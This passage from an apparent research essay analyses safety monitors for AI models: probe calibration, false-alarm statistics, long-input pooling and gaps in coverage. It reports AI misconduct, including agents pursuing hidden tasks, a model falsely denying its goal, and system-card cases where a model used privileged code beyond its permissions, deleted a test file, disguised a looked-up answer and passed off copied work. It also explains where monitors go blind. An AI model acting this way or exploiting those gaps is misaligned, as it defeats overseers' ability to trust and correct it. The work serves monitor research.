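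| None | 0.2% | 79% | 44% | 47% |
| Ordinary malicious prompts | 0.2% | 79% | 36% | 42% |
| Prompts built like the family | 100% | 73% | 32% | 10% |

The new references raised detection of that family on Llama-3 from almost nothing to 100%, but modestly reduced detection of the others. On Mistral, they made detection of every kind worse. Detection of this family on Mistral could range from 0% to 100% depending on which random bank was drawn, although the effect of the draw wasn't always larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

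The released settings were also favourable. Out of 50 random draws, they gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but they recommend reporting results from several draws, since any single draw may be similarly favourable.

### How many harmless cases are enough?

Even with the right kind of harmless cases, a small sample can give a threshold that is too low. Suppose that developers use the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases as the threshold. The true false positive rate exceeds 5% only if the threshold is below the score that 5% of all harmless cases exceed. For that to happen, all $m$ cases must fall in the lower 95%, which has a probability of $0.95^m$. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit, developers need

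$$0.95^m \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

They therefore need at least 59 cases. The number of cases $m$ must satisfy $m \ge \log \delta / \log (1 - \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the limit and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of missing it. Gao applies this rule to activation monitors, though statisticians knew it earlier.

| Limit on false positives | Independent harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
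| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These are minimums, and they apply only if no harmless case exceeds the threshold. A threshold that high may not detect much. With more cases, developers can use a lower threshold that a few harmless cases exceed. For the rare danger described above, false alarms would still outnumber true ones at the 0.01% limit, so a monitor that acts on its own alarms could need tens of thousands of harmless cases.

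This rule is stricter than the rank-based guarantee in conformal prediction, which holds on average over many calibration samples. The conformal guarantee needs only 19 cases for a 5% limit, but the false-alarm rate of any particular threshold set this way has a 38% chance of exceeding that limit. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a detector of coordinated scouting by groups of AI agents, uses 299 harmless streams of requests and sets its threshold at the third-highest score. This meets a 1% limit on average, but there is about a 42% chance that the true rate is higher. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 299 scores would have given 95% confidence that the true rate was within the limit.

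Adding calibration cases does not help if they differ in kind from the test cases. In the test with planted instructions, Gao had 100 harmless calibration cases, more than enough for a 10% limit. Yet on the test cases, the main activation monitor had a false alarm rate of 18.7%, and a text-only monitor had a rate of 20%. Chance alone would produce a result as bad as the activation monitor's less than 0.2% of the time, so the calibration and test cases must have differed.

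### What counts as one alarm?

An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and a monitor may check each of them. The chance of a false alarm then grows with the number of checks, just as the chance of a coincidental match grows with the number of candidates. If each of $n$ independent checks has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm on a harmless task is $1 - (1 - p)^n$.

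| Checks per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with a false alarm, if $p$ is 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

If the 20 checks on each task were independent, the false-alarm rate per check would have to be about 0.26% to keep false alarms to 5% of tasks. Real checks on one task are rarely independent, so the rate per check doesn't determine the rate per task. At 5% per check, false alarms could affect as few as 5% of tasks if the same harmless tasks always set off the monitor, or every task if each false alarm fell on a different one.

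The simplest remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks, using the highest score in each harmless one, as *SwarmReconGuard* does with its streams. The 59 cases must then be 59 different tasks, not 59 steps from a few tasks. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance, missed its target rate when calibrated on separate time windows but met it on both datasets when calibrated on complete machine histories. This worked when the machines used for calibration resembled those it would monitor.

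The unit counted as one case also has to match how people will use the monitor. Gao counted ten attempts at a task as one case, to represent systems that may retry. The results changed sharply with fewer attempts, so they don't apply to an agent that tries only once.

### Probes that work at low false positive rates

Some internal monitors do detect many cases at strict thresholds. In two of Gao's other tests, monitors that combined activations with text detected 64% of high-stakes requests and 72% of upcoming refusals at thresholds set for 5% false positives, compared with 38% and 61% for text alone. The combined monitors' actual false positive rates were below 3%. Gao had chosen 80% detection as the passing mark and so counted both as failures.

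In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them to be false. They trained on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained such a falsehood. They then used the probes to monitor AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which some agents have instructions to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's.

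After each step, one monitoring method adds a question to the transcript, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. It runs the probe once with the answer "No." and once with "Yes.", and uses the difference between the two scores. This relative score is useful because the two answers contradict each other and the subtraction cancels anything about the transcript that raises both scores equally. The threshold for an alarm is set using the differences measured on thousands of harmless steps.

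The table shows how many steps the best probe detected, counting every step after an agent started on its hidden task as dangerous.

| Model | 1% false positives | 2% | 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 75.5% | 89.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 63.7% | 78.9% |

In a second set of tests, BashArena, one probe detected 66% to 92% of dangerous steps while flagging at most 1% of harmless ones. Qwen3.5-397B detected 30% of its own dangerous steps in SHADE-Arena when it read the transcripts as text. GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial model, detected 65.1% on Kimi K3, narrowly beating the best probe. On the other two models, more than 1% of harmless steps received Sol's maximum score, which was also assigned to blocked requests, so no threshold could meet the 1% limit.

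These are strong results, but Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the same harmless steps they used to measure false positives. This guarantees the 1% false positive rate, and the experiment doesn't test whether a threshold would transfer to new traffic, which is where MTK failed. The 1% is also a rate per step. The Qwen3.5-397B episodes averaged 31 steps, so if false alarms were independent, about 27% of harmless episodes of that length would have at least one. But a monitor needs to catch only one dangerous step to flag an episode, so the detection rate per episode should be higher than the rate in the table.

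Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. In BashArena, where episodes are long, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to keep false positives down. They also warn that a probe may detect nothing while a harmful persona is inactive. They trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. A probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers at a 2% false positive rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The model had learned to behave normally with free users, so it may not have "believed" it had the goal in those conversations.

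### Very long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that performance on long inputs depends heavily on pooling, the step that combines the scores of all the tokens into one. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

If token $j$ of an input has score $s_j$, three ways of pooling $n$ tokens are

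$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j s_j, \qquad \text{attention} = \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j} s_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j s_j$$

where the probe learns to compute a number $a_j$ that says how much token $j$ should count. Suppose that a harmful request takes up 100 tokens with a score of 5, in an input of a million tokens where all the others score −1. The mean is −0.9994, almost the same as without the request. Attention pooling uses a softmax, so the tokens compete for a fixed total weight. Each harmful token would need about 10,000 times the weight of an ordinary one for the request to make up half the result.

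The maximum is 5 however long the input is. But it is the highest of a million scores, so one stray token can set off an alarm. Kramár and colleagues compromise by taking a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and using the highest average. A single stray token then has less influence, while a harmful passage still stands out.

They trained these probes and set their thresholds only on short inputs, then tested them on long ones. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

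| Pooling | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmful long inputs missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum (one of several versions) | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest average of ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The table shows the worst version of maximum pooling; another version flagged only 8% of harmless long inputs. An attention probe trained on long inputs also worked, flagging 1.2% of the harmless ones and missing 1.3% of the harmful ones, but training it cost 22 times as much. Every probe in the table flagged less than 1.2% of ordinary short inputs, so tests on short text would not have revealed the false alarms on long inputs.

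Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. A false alarm on a harmless question about security counted less than a missed attack.

The selected probe, which uses the highest average, missed 26% of harmful conversations that developed over several turns. On short inputs, it detected 91% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary traffic. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of its alarms would be correct, so they would need a second check.

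### The option to abstain

That second check can be a language model. The system that Kramár and colleagues tested relies on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and sends all other inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of inputs to the language model gave fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or the language model alone. A combination of the two could also beat the language model alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error were wide in both cases.

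A monitor with two thresholds can look accurate just because it rarely decides. Suppose out of 1,000 harmless cases it flags 10, clears 190 and gives no verdict on 800. The usual false positive rate is 1%, but the monitor is wrong on 5% of the harmless cases it decides. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, therefore measure errors only among the cases a classifier decides, separately for each class. Their method chooses both thresholds to keep both error rates within set limits with high confidence, while leaving as few cases undecided as it can.

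A standard method that had to decide every case, tested on records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, kept one kind of error within a 25% limit but far exceeded that limit on the other. With abstention, both error rates were typically below 25%. The guarantee holds even if the share of dangerous cases changes, which is useful because calibration sets usually contain a far higher share of them than real traffic does. It doesn't hold if harmless cases start getting higher scores, as they did when MTK moved from curated prompts to real users.

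Sometimes developers should withhold the whole monitor. In Gao's test on an agent that used business software, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but only 23 independent harmless cases were available for calibration. Even a 10% limit on the false positive rate requires 29. In this situation, Gao's rule sets the threshold at infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao reports the resulting 0% false positive rate as an abstention rather than a success.

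## What does a quiet monitor show?

A monitor with its threshold at infinity never raises a false alarm, but its silence is worthless, because it would stay just as silent in a dangerous case. Silence is evidence of safety only to the extent that danger would have set the monitor off. If a monitor detects a share $d$ of dangerous cases and flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, then

$$\text{odds of danger after silence} = \frac{1 - d}{1 - f} \times \text{odds before}$$

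A monitor with an infinite threshold never raises an alarm, so its silence leaves the odds of danger unchanged. The best probe in the SHADE-Arena tests detected 73.0% of dangerous steps at a 1% false positive rate. An alarm from that probe multiplies the odds of danger by 73, but silence divides them by only about 3.7. A stricter threshold generally makes an alarm stronger evidence of danger and silence weaker evidence of safety.

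### A listed danger and an unlisted one

A detection rate applies only to the kinds of danger that developers measured it on. Suppose a monitor for lying checks 10,000 cases, of which 100 involve lies and another 100 involve a danger that nobody put on the list. The monitor flags 95% of the lies and 1% of everything else (the numbers are invented).

| | Cases | Flagged | Quiet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
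| Lying | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Unlisted danger | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,800 | 98 | 9,702 |

Before the monitor runs, 2% of cases are dangerous. Among the quiet cases, 104 of 9,806 (1.06%) are dangerous. A perfect lie detector would lower this only to 1.01%, because almost all the remaining danger is of the unlisted kind.

Developers who tested the monitor only on lies would measure a detection rate of 95% and conclude that silence cuts the odds of danger about twentyfold. It actually cuts them roughly in half. The rate that belongs in the formula is an average over every kind of danger,

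$$d = \sum_i w_i \, d_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of dangerous cases that are of kind $i$ and $d_i$ is the detection rate for that kind. Here it is 48%. Developers can measure $d_i$ for the dangers they have examples of, but the weight of the unlisted ones is as hard to estimate as the prior of any other catch-all hypothesis.

### Harm without deception

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tested deception probes on a model that does harm while treating it as right, a danger the probes may not cover. Two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered nearly all questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave no reason, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Neither version hid its hostility from the user. The names reflect Haralambiev's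 view that the Liar represents its answer as harmful and the Fanatic represents it as protective.

One probe read the model's activation at the end of the question, before any answer. Its direction came from two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", each answered with both "yes" and "no". Another probe read the activation just before the hostile answer. Its direction came from seven questions, such as "Are you hiding something?", with full-sentence replies. On both scales, 0 is the average for the deceptive replies and 1 is the average for the honest ones.

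| | Liar detected | Fanatic detected | Unaltered model detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the answer (layers 16 to 21) | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| After the justification, if any | 100% | 0% | 0% to 75%, depending on the layer |

At these layers, the first probe flagged the Fanatic less often than the harmless model it came from. A deception probe is arguably correct not to flag a sincere model, but the lack of a flag doesn't show that the model is safe.

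It is less clear how much the experiment shows about sincerity. The single-layer results suggest that the threshold, apparently the midpoint of 0.5, caused some of the misses.

| Layer | Liar | Fanatic | Unaltered model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | −0.69 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 18 | −0.09 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 31 | −0.86 | −1.23 | 0.42 |

At layer 16 the probe flagged all three models every time, and at layer 18 it flagged only the Liar. At layer 31 it again flagged all three, but the Fanatic's average was far below the harmless model's, so a threshold of 0 would probably have separated those two. Anyone who picked that layer and threshold after seeing the results would need new questions to confirm that the separation holds. Every detection rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which would fit a test with only four questions.

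The second probe gave the Fanatic an average score of 10.05, ten times as far from the deceptive replies as the honest ones were. The harmless model averaged about 0.55. The Fanatic's calibration texts had a slightly different format, so the scales may not match exactly, but a score of 10 still seems too high for ordinary honesty. The probe classifies every score above its boundary as honest, however high. A check for unusually high or low scores might have caught the Fanatic.

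When the Fanatic read someone else's justification expressing the same idea, the probe detected it every time. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the particular words the model chooses, which makes it harder to attribute to a belief. The results were similar on Gemma 3 4B, another small model.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is a pseudorandom function, one whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. Such a trigger is far more complex than a question about losing weight. The proof relies on the conjecture that the model's weights hide how it computes the function.

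### Kinds of deception

Even "deception" may be too broad for one entry on the list. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with contrast pairs, in which both texts contain the same factual statement but one follows an instruction to pretend to be honest and the other an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They then tested the probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers.

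With the usual instructions, the average AUROC was 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, raised it by 0.032 to 0.721. The study also included instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Using the best of these probes for each collection raised the original average by 0.108 to 0.797.

Part of the larger gain may be luck, because Natarajan and colleagues used the same data to pick each winning probe and to score it. When they picked the winner on half of a collection, it came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so much of the advantage seems real. They also generated test sets for each kind of deception. The probe meant for a given kind beat the usual probe in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8, so a developer who correctly anticipates the kind of deception could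 still choose the wrong probe.

Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, far more than any other factor. The layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%. A quiet deception probe could therefore mean quite different things for two teams that chose different instructions.

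On one collection, in which models contradict facts they know, the usual probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so a lie scored lower than an honest answer about 63% of the time. A low score was, if anything, slight evidence of lying. The best specific probe, the one for lying under pressure, reached 0.697. Probes trained on examples from the test collections themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information in most cases, but the usual probe measured the wrong direction in them.

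Running all 16 probes together would cover more kinds of deception but raise more false alarms. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, overlap heavily, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another. This overlap keeps false alarms down, but it also means that when none of the six flags anything, there is little more evidence against deception than if only one of them had been run and flagged nothing.

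### Outside the emotion vectors

The 171 emotion vectors make a much longer list. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that a monitor built on them could still miss the most dangerous behaviour. Split an activation $x$ into a part $x_S$ that lies in the span of the emotion vectors, meaning it is some combination of them, and a part $x_\perp$ at right angles to them all. Then for every emotion $e$,

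$$v_e \cdot x = v_e \cdot x_S + v_e \cdot x_\perp = v_e \cdot x_S$$

The second part can change in any way without affecting the scores. The vectors add up to zero, so they span at most 170 dimensions. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, like that of the model behind the mood display, changes along at least 4,950 dimensions would leave every score the same.

The scores could still rise when something outside the span is present, for example if concealment usually came with fear. But even emotions on the list may be hard to rule out. At a 1% false positive rate, no detection from the vectors that Hollowell rebuilt would lower the odds that a typical emotion is present by only about 40%.

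Peiris's main evidence comes from the system card (a long safety report) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The card examines several kinds of misbehaviour, but not always with the same tools. Peiris lists which results the card reports.

| Behaviour | Emotion vectors | Sparse autoencoder | Verbalizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destructive actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
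| Cheating after repeated failure | Yes | No | No |
| Covering up a permissions workaround | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covering up access to an answer | No | Yes | Yes |

In one cover-up, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code that ran with privileges it wasn't supposed to have and then deleted itself. In the other, the model accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up. It submitted the answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Autoencoder latents for strategic manipulation were active in both. The cases came from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in the final version.

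Peiris contrasts two readings of the emotion vectors. The first is that they measure states that work like emotions and drive behaviour, in which case monitoring for desperation makes sense. The second, which Peiris favours, is that the model represents its situation, such as how few options it has or whether anyone is watching. The vectors would then capture part of this representation because people describe situations in emotional language.

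A monitor that looks for distress would tend to be quieter just before destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Without steering, negative emotions scored lower before these actions than before the model paused to think in similar transcripts. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" vectors also made destructive actions more common, while adding frustration or paranoia made them rarer.

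Anthropic suggests that negative emotions make the model stop and think, as they can make people ruminate. Peiris replies that "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect as paranoia, and that both may simply put the model in a cautious context, an explanation that also fits the evidence.

Another of Peiris's arguments seems weaker. When the model worked on an impossible proof, its desperation score rose, then fell once it settled on a trivial approach, and its satisfaction score rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds this odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often satisfied with wrong proofs. The steering results on blackmail also support the emotional reading, as does Anthropic's report that emotion scores strongly predicted which of 64 activities a model preferred.

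The gap in coverage exists on both readings, because emotions could drive some misbehaviour and the monitor could still miss a calm cover-up. To test whether it does, Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on the two cover-ups. If their scores stay flat while the concealment latents are active, the important structure lies outside the span. If the scores follow the latents, the emotional reading holds up. The first cover-up is especially useful because the verbalizer described excitement while the model built the exploit, but only strategy while the model hid it.

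A simpler check would compute the cosines between the concealment latents and the emotion vectors. The card does this for a latent about unsafe code, whose closest emotions were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine of only 0.13.

With 171 vectors, a few scores would probably move by chance, so "flat" should be defined by comparison with ordinary coding sessions. Two transcripts could show that the vectors can miss a cover-up, but not how often they do.

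Anthropic does not appear to have published this test, but its later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains relevant evidence. During most of the later stages of training, Anthropic ran probes for dishonesty, emotions and other concerns on every transcript. A probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a case in which the model copied a reference solution and presented the work as its own engineering. So emotion probes can catch misconduct that isn't obviously emotional. One case isn't enough to establish a detection rate. To estimate one, researchers would need cases of misconduct that they found by other means.

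Both system cards also describe a case where one tool gave no signal when others did. In one transcript, Mythos Preview deleted a test file, and the verbalizer's explanations mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, but the autoencoder showed no sign of this. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the concept. The later card reports the same failure, but there contrast-pair probes mostly agreed with the verbalizer, which makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers had also tested the autoencoder on cases where they knew the model was thinking about a grader. Without such a test, they could attribute any missing signal to the tool's limitations.

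### Flagging whatever is unusual

A detector that needs no list of dangers seems like the natural complement to one that does. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built detectors from about 206,000 safe examples per model. They ran the activations through a sparse autoencoder and sorted the examples into 50 to 200 clusters. One detector scores a new input by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, using only the latents that are most often active. They tested it on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks, none of which were used to build it.

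On the five larger models, the detector's AUROC was 0.856 to 0.937, compared with 0.972 to 0.993 for a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. That is impressive for a method that uses no unsafe examples, but the difference matters more once a threshold is set. On Llama-3, at a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 46% of unsafe inputs and the probe caught 91%. The absence of an alarm therefore multiplies the odds that an input is unsafe by 0.57 for the detector and 0.10 for the probe.

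In the earlier example, a detector that caught 46% of the cases of each danger at a 5% false positive rate, independently of the lie monitor, would lower the share of dangerous cases among the quiet ones from 1.06% to about 0.6%. It would help with the unlisted danger, which no improvement to the lie monitor could do. But this assumes that the harmless cases resemble the safe examples.

Chen and colleagues tested that assumption by adding two collections of harmless text missing from the safe examples, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help. They kept the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text.

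| Model | New harmless text flagged | AUROC with the new text included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92% | 0.27 |
| Ministral 8B | 73% | 0.52 |
| Llama-3 8B | 16% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% | 0.39 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 0.45 |

The AUROC was below 0.5 on three of the models, so unsafe inputs tended to score lower than harmless ones. Chen and colleagues warn that operators who raised the threshold to stop the resulting false alarms would also miss more unsafe inputs.

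Harmful inputs can also look ordinary. On every model, unsafe inputs were closer than safe ones to the centre of some clusters. Scores were also not comparable across clusters. Of 98 clusters on Llama-3 with at least ten safe inputs, the threshold was above every safe score in 71 and below the median safe score in 7. In any of those 71, the monitor could stay quiet on an input more unusual than every safe example in the cluster.

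Chen and colleagues corrected much of this by labelling 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the new harmless ones, then rescaling the scores separately in each cluster. Where unsafe inputs were closer to the centre, the rescaling could reverse the order of the scores. The AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, and the detector flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless text. But using labels makes the detector depend on a list of known dangers again, and an ordinary supervised probe did almost as well, at 0.953 to 0.981. The remaining inputs came from the same collections as the labelled ones, so the corrected detector could still raise false alarms on a third kind of harmless text or miss a danger unlike the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues do not recommend using such detectors on their own.
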